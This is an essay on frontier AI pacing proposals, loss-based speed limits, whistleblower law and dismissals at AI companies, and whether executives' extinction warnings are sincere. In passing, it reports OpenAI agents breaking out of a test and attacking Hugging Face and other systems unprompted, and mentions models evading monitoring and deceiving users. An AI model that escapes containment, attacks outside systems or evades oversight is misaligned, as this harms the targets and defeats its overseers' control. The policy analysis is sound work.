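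A few days later Amodei published a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He had since changed his mind about the pace of development because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

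He proposed three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. Evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't slow it down themselves. The second step may need government help because an agreement among competitors to delay their products can break competition law. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well, but he did not want companies to stop training models.

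In November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, but he still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. This is in some tension with Anthropic's June appeal, though someone can want a way to slow or stop development without wanting to use it now.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signers included safety researchers and others who wanted faster AI development.

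Anthropic could accept the description of its conduct and still reject the conclusion. It warns about self-improving AI and is among the companies closest to building it. Whether this makes the world less safe depends on what its rivals would do without Anthropic. The criticism of its February decision is stronger. A company may have good reasons to drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, but outsiders then have less reason to rely on the promises that replace it.

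### What should a speed limit measure?

OpenAI also wanted a common limit. In October, Altman presented employees with three proposals for pacing AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which predicted that the company would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree. In late November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

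Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, predicting the next word is as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed loosening the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and requiring each company to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say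 where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Without those details, a company that went fast would still do better than one that kept to the limit.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

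The first problem with limiting loss is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, which lowers its loss, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Kaplan gave examples from OpenAI's models, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

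Companies could also cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse, at almost no cost and without making the model weaker. A limit on the first stage would also encourage them to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggested also tracking how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

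These are good objections to relying on loss alone. But a company has an interest in choosing a measure that restrains its rivals first, so outsiders should check any proposed limit against each company's models. Separately, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It expects these numbers to change if companies coordinate.

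Publishing such figures could make an agreement easier to enforce, because companies would know more about how capable each other's models are. But it also carries the danger that Armstrong and colleagues described. If the companies then fail to agree, each will know more precisely how close its rivals are, and a narrow lead may persuade it to take fewer precautions.

### China and the investors

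American companies also worry about rivals that might not join an agreement. According to Axios, the companies and US policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, as models that anyone can download are closing the gap. Amodei wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, so he proposes both slower progress at home and restrictions on exports to China. In the racing model, a larger lead would give American companies more room to be careful. But restrictions could also increase hostility and make the international cooperation in his third step harder.

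*Making Sense of the Death Race* doubts that fear of China is the real motive. People at OpenAI didn't give this reason when the company began, and anyone who thought both an American and a Chinese superintelligence would be disastrous should at least have proposed a treaty. This is a fair point about the early years, but it applies less to people who now ask for international coordination. Amodei also welcomed the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. However, the US government has given companies little encouragement to slow down at home. At the signing of the September accord, its message to them was to press ahead and police themselves, as Basu (2026) puts it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

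Slowing down would also disappoint investors. Axios estimated that about 40 per cent of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a third of Americans' wealth was in those shares. A company that delays a model may therefore face pressure from its investors even if no competitor overtakes it.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, thinks these incentives make it a mistake to let the companies police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure increases the risks, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion ahead of its public offering. Amodei can be sincere about the danger and still lead a company whose investors expect it to grow as fast as possible.

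OpenAI's leaders also argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If a few leading companies agreed to slow down together, they could use the agreement to keep out new competitors, so reducing one long-term risk might increase another. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who signed the July statement, warned that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

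OpenAI's founders once hoped to avoid pressure from investors altogether. In 2017 Altman said that OpenAI was a non-profit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". *An Open Letter* quoted him when it called for the non-profit to keep control of the company. Brockman said that the mission was for AGI to go well, whether or not OpenAI built it. A team that believed this would have zero enmity in the racing model, so it would have no reason to cut corners to win. But investors in OpenAI have a reason to care who wins, because they make little or nothing from a rival's success.

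## What happens to employees who raise concerns?

An employee who thinks her company is taking too much risk can object internally, report it to a government, warn the public or leave. People at frontier AI companies have tried all four. Some risked losing a fortune, and others say they lost their jobs because of it.

### Dangerous but legal

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. If an accountant tells the authorities that her company is hiding losses from shareholders, she is reporting fraud, and federal law forbids the company to punish her. If an engineer tells them that her company is about to train a model it may be unable to control, she could be describing something legal, so these laws may not protect her.

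The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Government employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Private employees generally aren't, because the laws that cover them deal with particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of lawbreaking. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

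### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI also used its contracts to keep former employees quiet. Staff received part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company, on the condition that they would sign a "general release" if they left. In a general release, two sides usually give up legal claims against each other. But OpenAI's version also banned departing employees from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the ban existed. They had 60 days to sign.

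The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms on 17 May 2024. She wrote that people who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, stood to lose nearly $2 million.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. If so, he had missed a threat in his own company's standard paperwork. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because few people would risk millions of dollars to test it. Vox later obtained hundreds of pages of documents and found two cases in which OpenAI's termination papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find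 a lawyer.

About a week after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. According to CNBC's reporting, reproduced in *OpenAI fallout*, the company also removed the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released people who had already accepted it, unless their agreement also barred OpenAI from criticising them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that in July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements could also have penalised staff for taking concerns to federal regulators.

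### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 withheld their names. Of the five who still worked at one of the companies, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

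The signatories argued that the companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems that governments and the public don't. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They asked the companies to:

1. drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and never punish critics by withholding vested pay;
2. create a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
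3. let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, if they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that employees should try an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, and a company and a worried employee would probably disagree about that.

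### What the companies offer now

OpenAI had opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, a month before the exit agreements became public, according to its web page on the *Raising Concerns Policy*. In October 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit led by Sayidali's co-author Karl Koch, reviewed a longer version of the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company and found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of the group's 13 recommendations.

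OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees and contractors report any good-faith concern that a model might harm customers, other people or society, without having to show that anyone broke a law. A compliance team discusses the concern with experts and can pass it to senior leaders or a board committee. The team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but this is not a formal investigation.

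The policy is therefore meant to get knowledge to the people who decide, but it leaves the decision to them. It could have helped Ruth, the invented tester, if her warning never reached the chief executive, but not if he or she read it and released the model anyway.

OpenAI's staff may also go to regulators or to Congress without telling the company. Giving confidential information to journalists or other outsiders without permission counts as misconduct, with some exceptions under EU law. AIWI found no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to appeal to the board, and warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable.

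Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers breaches of its safety framework. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a whistleblowing policy. xAI said in a company survey that it had a private policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Recruits can't read a private policy before deciding where to work, though it could be as good as OpenAI's.

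There is little good evidence on whether employees trust these channels. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy, but it gives no figures, and it campaigns for companies to publish such policies. It also cites research in which over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people try it first. Even among people who won awards from the SEC for their information, three quarters had first raised the problem at work, according to *Call on AI companies*.

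However, employees who report concerns only to their company can have less legal protection. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a finance law passed after the 2008 crash, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have also gone to the SEC.

### California, Europe and Congress

California's Senate Bill 53 protects some warnings even when the activity they describe is legal. Suppose Ruth works in California and takes her findings to the state's attorney general. She would probably count as a "covered employee", which the law defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Her company could not lawfully punish her if she had reasonable cause to believe that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

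That second condition is demanding. Ruth would need grounds to connect her test results to a single incident large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, such as one with more than 50 deaths. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that such a high and uncertain threshold may discourage people from reporting. Small changes to the story would also alter her position:

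| Change to Ruth's case | Would California law protect her? |
|---|---|
| She is a contractor | Probably not |
| She works on billing and reports the same danger | Probably not, unless a law has been broken |
| She reports that her company, a large developer, misled the public about catastrophic risk | Yes, whatever her job there |
| She gives her findings to a journalist or a safety non-profit | Not explicitly, even in an emergency |

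Ruth could sue if the company dismissed her after a protected report. If she showed that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. This helps employees because an employer's motives are hard to prove. The state penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier AI company.

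The law also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. But a company may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report if only a few people could have known its contents.

The European Union protects a wider group of people, but its protection covers reports of breaches of EU law. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the EU opened an online channel in November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI companies. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

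Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, although artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that some member states may be slow to apply this. In limited circumstances the rules also protect people who go public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The rules would probably be little help to an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco.

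The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, would fill the main gap in American law. It would protect private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

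The bill was still in its first committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. But the protections were still only a proposal going into the autumn, and Congress has been slow to act on AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

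### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had lost trust in him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Korbak said he was told it was for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and that he got nothing in writing. Wang said she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

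OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier" under her own name, but OpenAI probably didn't dismiss her for that, since it endorsed the statement itself. Even if the researchers' account is correct, the law would probably not help them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one.

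Other cases are just as hard to judge from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. A former xAI engineer alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

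An employer can often find some other reason to punish a critic, and an employee who deserved dismissal can claim retaliation. Colleagues who can't tell which happened may keep quiet either way. So Wang and the others could be right that their dismissals frightened people at OpenAI, even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A description of OpenAI's infrastructure could help someone steal a model, and a detailed account of how a tester got dangerous instructions out of one could help others do the same. Competitors could copy a training method that took years to develop. Confidentiality can also help a company learn about its models' faults, because engineers may describe them more frankly if they don't expect to read their words in a newspaper. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that trade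 secrets need protection.

These reasons are weaker when an employee wants to reveal only that a model failed a test. She could say that the model deceived its users in a fifth of trials without explaining how the company built it. Competitors might still learn something about the model's abilities. The company might also want her to stay silent because the news could alarm investors, but that is no reason for the public to accept her silence.

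Employees can report concerns to a government, whose officials can examine company secrets without publishing them. This compromise works only if officials can act on what they learn. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change course, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. A fully protected report could therefore lead to no action.

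### Why did 267 people sign anonymously?

About 24 per cent of the first 1,134 signers of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names on akrolsmir's copy of the list, although Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The figure doesn't measure how many people fear their employer. Some of the anonymous signers worked at Google or Meta, whose position was less clear. Others may have signed before their company endorsed the statement, or may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers or trouble with a future employer. The figure could also understate the fear, because the most frightened employees may never have signed if they didn't trust the organisers with their names.

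If anonymity were much more common at Google and Meta than at Anthropic and OpenAI, fear of the employer would be a likely reason. In 2024, six of the 13 "Right to Warn" signatories (46 per cent) were anonymous. The share was lower in 2026, but this is poor evidence that speaking out has become safer, because the 2024 signatories were criticising their companies directly.

### Leaving or staying to argue

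Employees who resign can warn people who would never see an internal memo. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic drew lawmakers' attention, according to NPR. Kokotajlo refused to sign one of the agreements, and once journalists had reported on them, his refusal helped end a practice that affected hundreds of his colleagues. But former employees must usually still keep company information confidential, so the public mostly hears their opinions without the test results behind them. They also stop seeing new models, so what they know soon goes out of date.

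Employees who stay can use their inside knowledge. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which helped to reveal the attack's scale and how badly the agents had behaved. He could not have done that job after resigning. However, staying is also convenient for someone with unvested shares, and an employee can win many small arguments while the company goes ahead with the project that worries her most. She could guard against this by writing down in advance what the company would have to do for her to leave.

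Departures also change the average opinion of those who remain. Suppose that a company has 100 researchers. Twenty put the chance of a catastrophe at 30 per cent and 80 put it at 5 per cent, so the average is 10 per cent. If ten of the worried researchers resign, the average among the remaining 90 falls to

(10 × 30 + 80 × 5) ÷ 90 ≈ 7.8 per cent.

The company's staff are now less worried on average, though no one has changed their mind. If the company replaces the ten with people who put the chance at 5 per cent, the average estimate falls further, to 7.5 per cent.

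A resignation could also have the opposite effect by making colleagues reconsider. In the example, the 90 who remain would have to raise their estimates by an average of 2.2 percentage points to cancel out the loss. Coxon's colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported him publicly, but both were already worried, so their support doesn't show that he changed anyone's mind. A company could measure whether a prominent departure changes minds by surveying the same staff anonymously before and after it.

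Worried researchers who leave one AI company often join another. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI's safety staff, signed the July 2026 statement as an Anthropic employee. So did Daniel Ziegler, who had signed the 2024 letter as a former OpenAI employee. Such moves can make the new company more cautious and the old one less so. If the least careful companies set the pace, as Anthropic fears, a worried researcher might do more good at the company she trusts least, as long as somebody there listens to her.

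## Are the companies' own warnings sincere?

Critics ask whether the leaders of frontier AI companies believe their own warnings about extinction or give them because doing so is to their advantage. A chief executive who gives such a warning gets invited to testify in Congress, while an engineer who publicly gives the same warning about her employer's technology may lose her job.

### The statement of May 2023

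On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people had found it difficult to voice such fears, and that it was meant to show how many experts shared them.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement on AI extinction. So did executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta", according to the organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, also lists several company founders among the signers, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and two of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI.

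The statement did not commit its signatories to anything. Anthropic had announced $450 million in new funding a week earlier, and it could spend all of it on larger models without contradicting the statement.

People have explained such warnings in three ways. The simplest explanation, which many of the companies' own researchers give, is that the leaders believe them. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that talk of doom is a kind of advertising because it makes the technology sound very powerful. Others think the companies want to shape the rules. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with free, open models. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", which means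 shaping regulation to benefit the companies it applies to. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google forced out in 2020, makes the related complaint that talk of distant catastrophes draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

The critics have interests too. Ng and Sacks invest in technology companies. Yann LeCun, who made the same accusation as Ng, worked for Meta. A licensing system would have been especially awkward for Meta because it gave its models away.

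### What they said before they had products

If the leaders are sincere, they should have given similar warnings in private and before they had customers, and several did. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its existence, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Later that year he said that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime.

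The early evidence for Amodei is narrower. In 2016, while working at Google, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited paper about AI accidents, with Chris Olah and others. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to. The paper shows that Amodei worried about controlling AI five years before Anthropic existed, but not that he expected a catastrophe.

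Even early warnings may have been self-interested. Altman had no chatbot to sell in 2015, but he would soon need donors and researchers, and a frightening problem attracts both. Private messages are better evidence because they have a smaller audience, and Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made many of them public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. But Musk had already called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and Altman wanted his money, so Altman had reason to write this even if he didn't believe it.

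A message from September 2017 is stronger evidence of sincerity. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that for the same reason they did not want Musk to control OpenAI. Musk was the organisation's largest donor, and he left its board a few months later. If they had raised the danger only to attract money, they would probably not have cited it when opposing him.

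The lawsuit also produced Brockman's private journal, in which he asked himself in 2017 what would take him to $1 billion. He could have wanted to be rich and still sincerely feared a dictatorship, and anyone who expects a technology to transform the world has reason to feel both.

When a company acts against its own interests, that is better evidence of sincerity than speeches or emails. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The two sides were still in court in the autumn. The refusal won Anthropic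 some new customers, but it could not have counted on that beforehand. This suggests that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about misuse and the concentration of power. It is weaker evidence that they mean their warnings about extinction, because the dispute was about what people would do with the models.

### Does fear sell AI?

The companies with the most AI to sell mostly play down fears about it, which we wouldn't expect if frightening people were good marketing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang compared Nvidia's technology to a microwave oven. The Future of Life Institute reports that LeCun called the existential threat "complete B.S." while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that Meta's president of global affairs spoke of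 a "moral panic", and that Google's Sundar Pichai told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out.

A defender of the marketing explanation could reply that these large companies already had customers and reputations to protect, whereas a start-up needs to be noticed. This reply has some merit. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want politicians to think Facebook was doing harm.

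OpenAI's warnings became milder as the company grew. In early 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". By 2025, when OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". If OpenAI had found that fear helped sales, it would not have softened its warnings when it had the most to sell.

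Anthropic has kept up its warnings, and they may well help it. Some investors thought so before it sold shares to the public. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quotes one who said the attention was what a company would want while promoting an offering. Another, Paul Kedrosky, said some investors feared the attention would backfire by tempting the White House to take a stake. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert was much less worried about the end of humanity than about ordinary security failures that would cost money.

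Recruits may be a more important audience. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to the website The State of AI. A company that competes for a few thousand researchers, many of them worried about AI, gains a lot from sounding worried too. Sincere warnings would attract these researchers at least as well as insincere ones, and probably better, since new employees would soon notice if the leaders didn't mean what they said.

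Marketing doesn't explain well why these warnings began, but it better explains why a company repeats some of them and drops others. A company that wants to seem powerful can also talk about curing cancer, without frightening people or giving lawyers statements to use against it. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. If a model did serious harm, the victims could use those statements to show that the company had foreseen it.

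### Do the warnings help to shape the rules?

A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would support rules with high fixed costs. If a licence costs $20 million in testing and legal fees, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 per cent of it, while a start-up with $10 million can't afford one.

In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman proposed to senators that a federal agency license the most capable models, with outside audits. Licensing could have protected OpenAI's lead at the time, and it would have been hardest on companies such as Meta that release models for anyone to download and change. Altman said he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, but critics still had reason to be suspicious. The effect of a licensing law depends on where legislators set the threshold, and OpenAI would have had more influence over that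 than any start-up.

OpenAI's private lobbying suggests that it was not using fear to obtain heavy regulation. In 2022 it sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. A company that wanted heavy regulation would have welcomed that stricter classification. TIME obtained the paper and published it in June 2023, a month after the Senate hearing. The final Act did not treat such systems as high-risk by default.

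Altman's later statements follow no straight line:

| Date | What Altman said about government control |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | A federal agency should license the most capable models |
| May 2025 | Requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership |
| February 2026 | The world urgently needs regulation, and perhaps a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency |
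| November 2026 | Companies should agree on limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one |

The change between 2023 and 2025 has at least three possible explanations. Altman may have become less afraid, as his milder language suggests, because millions of people had used ChatGPT without disaster. He may have adapted to the politics, since the senators of 2023 wanted to hear about safety and the Trump administration wanted to hear about beating China. Or he may have followed his company's interests. OpenAI's value rose from about $29 billion in early 2023 to $300 billion by the spring of 2025. By then it also had several close competitors, and needing a licence would have delayed its products.

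His return to stronger language in 2026 helps to separate these explanations. Greater confidence could explain his milder language in 2025 but not the change in 2026, unless something frightened him again. That may have happened in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies' systems. But he was already calling for urgent regulation in February, at a summit in India attended by many governments that wanted to regulate AI, so the audience seems to explain some of the variation. The November proposal resembles licensing, though nobody has yet been named to issue the licences. A fair test of what he believes would be whether he repeats it to an official who dislikes the idea.

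The complaint about distraction is easier to test. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI wiping out humanity, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. People in every group remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

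Legislators have less time than readers of headlines, so warnings could still keep them from addressing other subjects. This doesn't seem to have happened in California. A few weeks after passing Senate Bill 53, its law on catastrophic risk, the state enacted rules for companion chatbots in response to harm teenagers had already suffered.

### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. US law requires it to include risk factors, meaning anything that could harm the investment. Most companies write about competition, regulation and the economy. Anthropic also wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

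Journalists focused on that phrase, but the full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is more guarded. Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about such risks, but did not say that it shared them. It also said that the danger would arise only if developers failed to use appropriate safeguards. But elsewhere Anthropic admitted that its own safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already bypassed them. An investor who reads both passages will conclude that the condition for the danger may have been met.

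In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the whole filing and concludes that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and played the danger down quite a lot. Amodei is blunter when he writes under his own name. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough to use it.

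This difference counts against the marketing explanation. A company that used the end of the world to raise money should have emphasized it in the document written for investors, but the company seems to have wanted to look like a normal business there. However, Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, suggests that enormous risk and enormous potential are together the company's main selling point. The founders also told prospective shareholders that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, so investors could feel that buying the shares made the world safer.

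Anthropic was franker about commercial pressure. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, it told investors that new models drive its revenue and that no company can stay among the leaders without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). In the published version, it warned that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Mowshowitz also read the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

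Ten days after Amodei published his September essay on pacing the frontier, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reports that three people had told Reuters shortly beforehand that the company was considering a release to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amodei had asked for a common limit, not a halt, so he didn't break a promise. But the timing suggests that competition influenced when Anthropic released models more than the essay did.

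Anthropic can't blame its new shareholders for all of this pressure. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people the company affects. Investors who object to giving up revenue for safety can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders if the founders want to do it.

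### Why a prospectus differs from a speech

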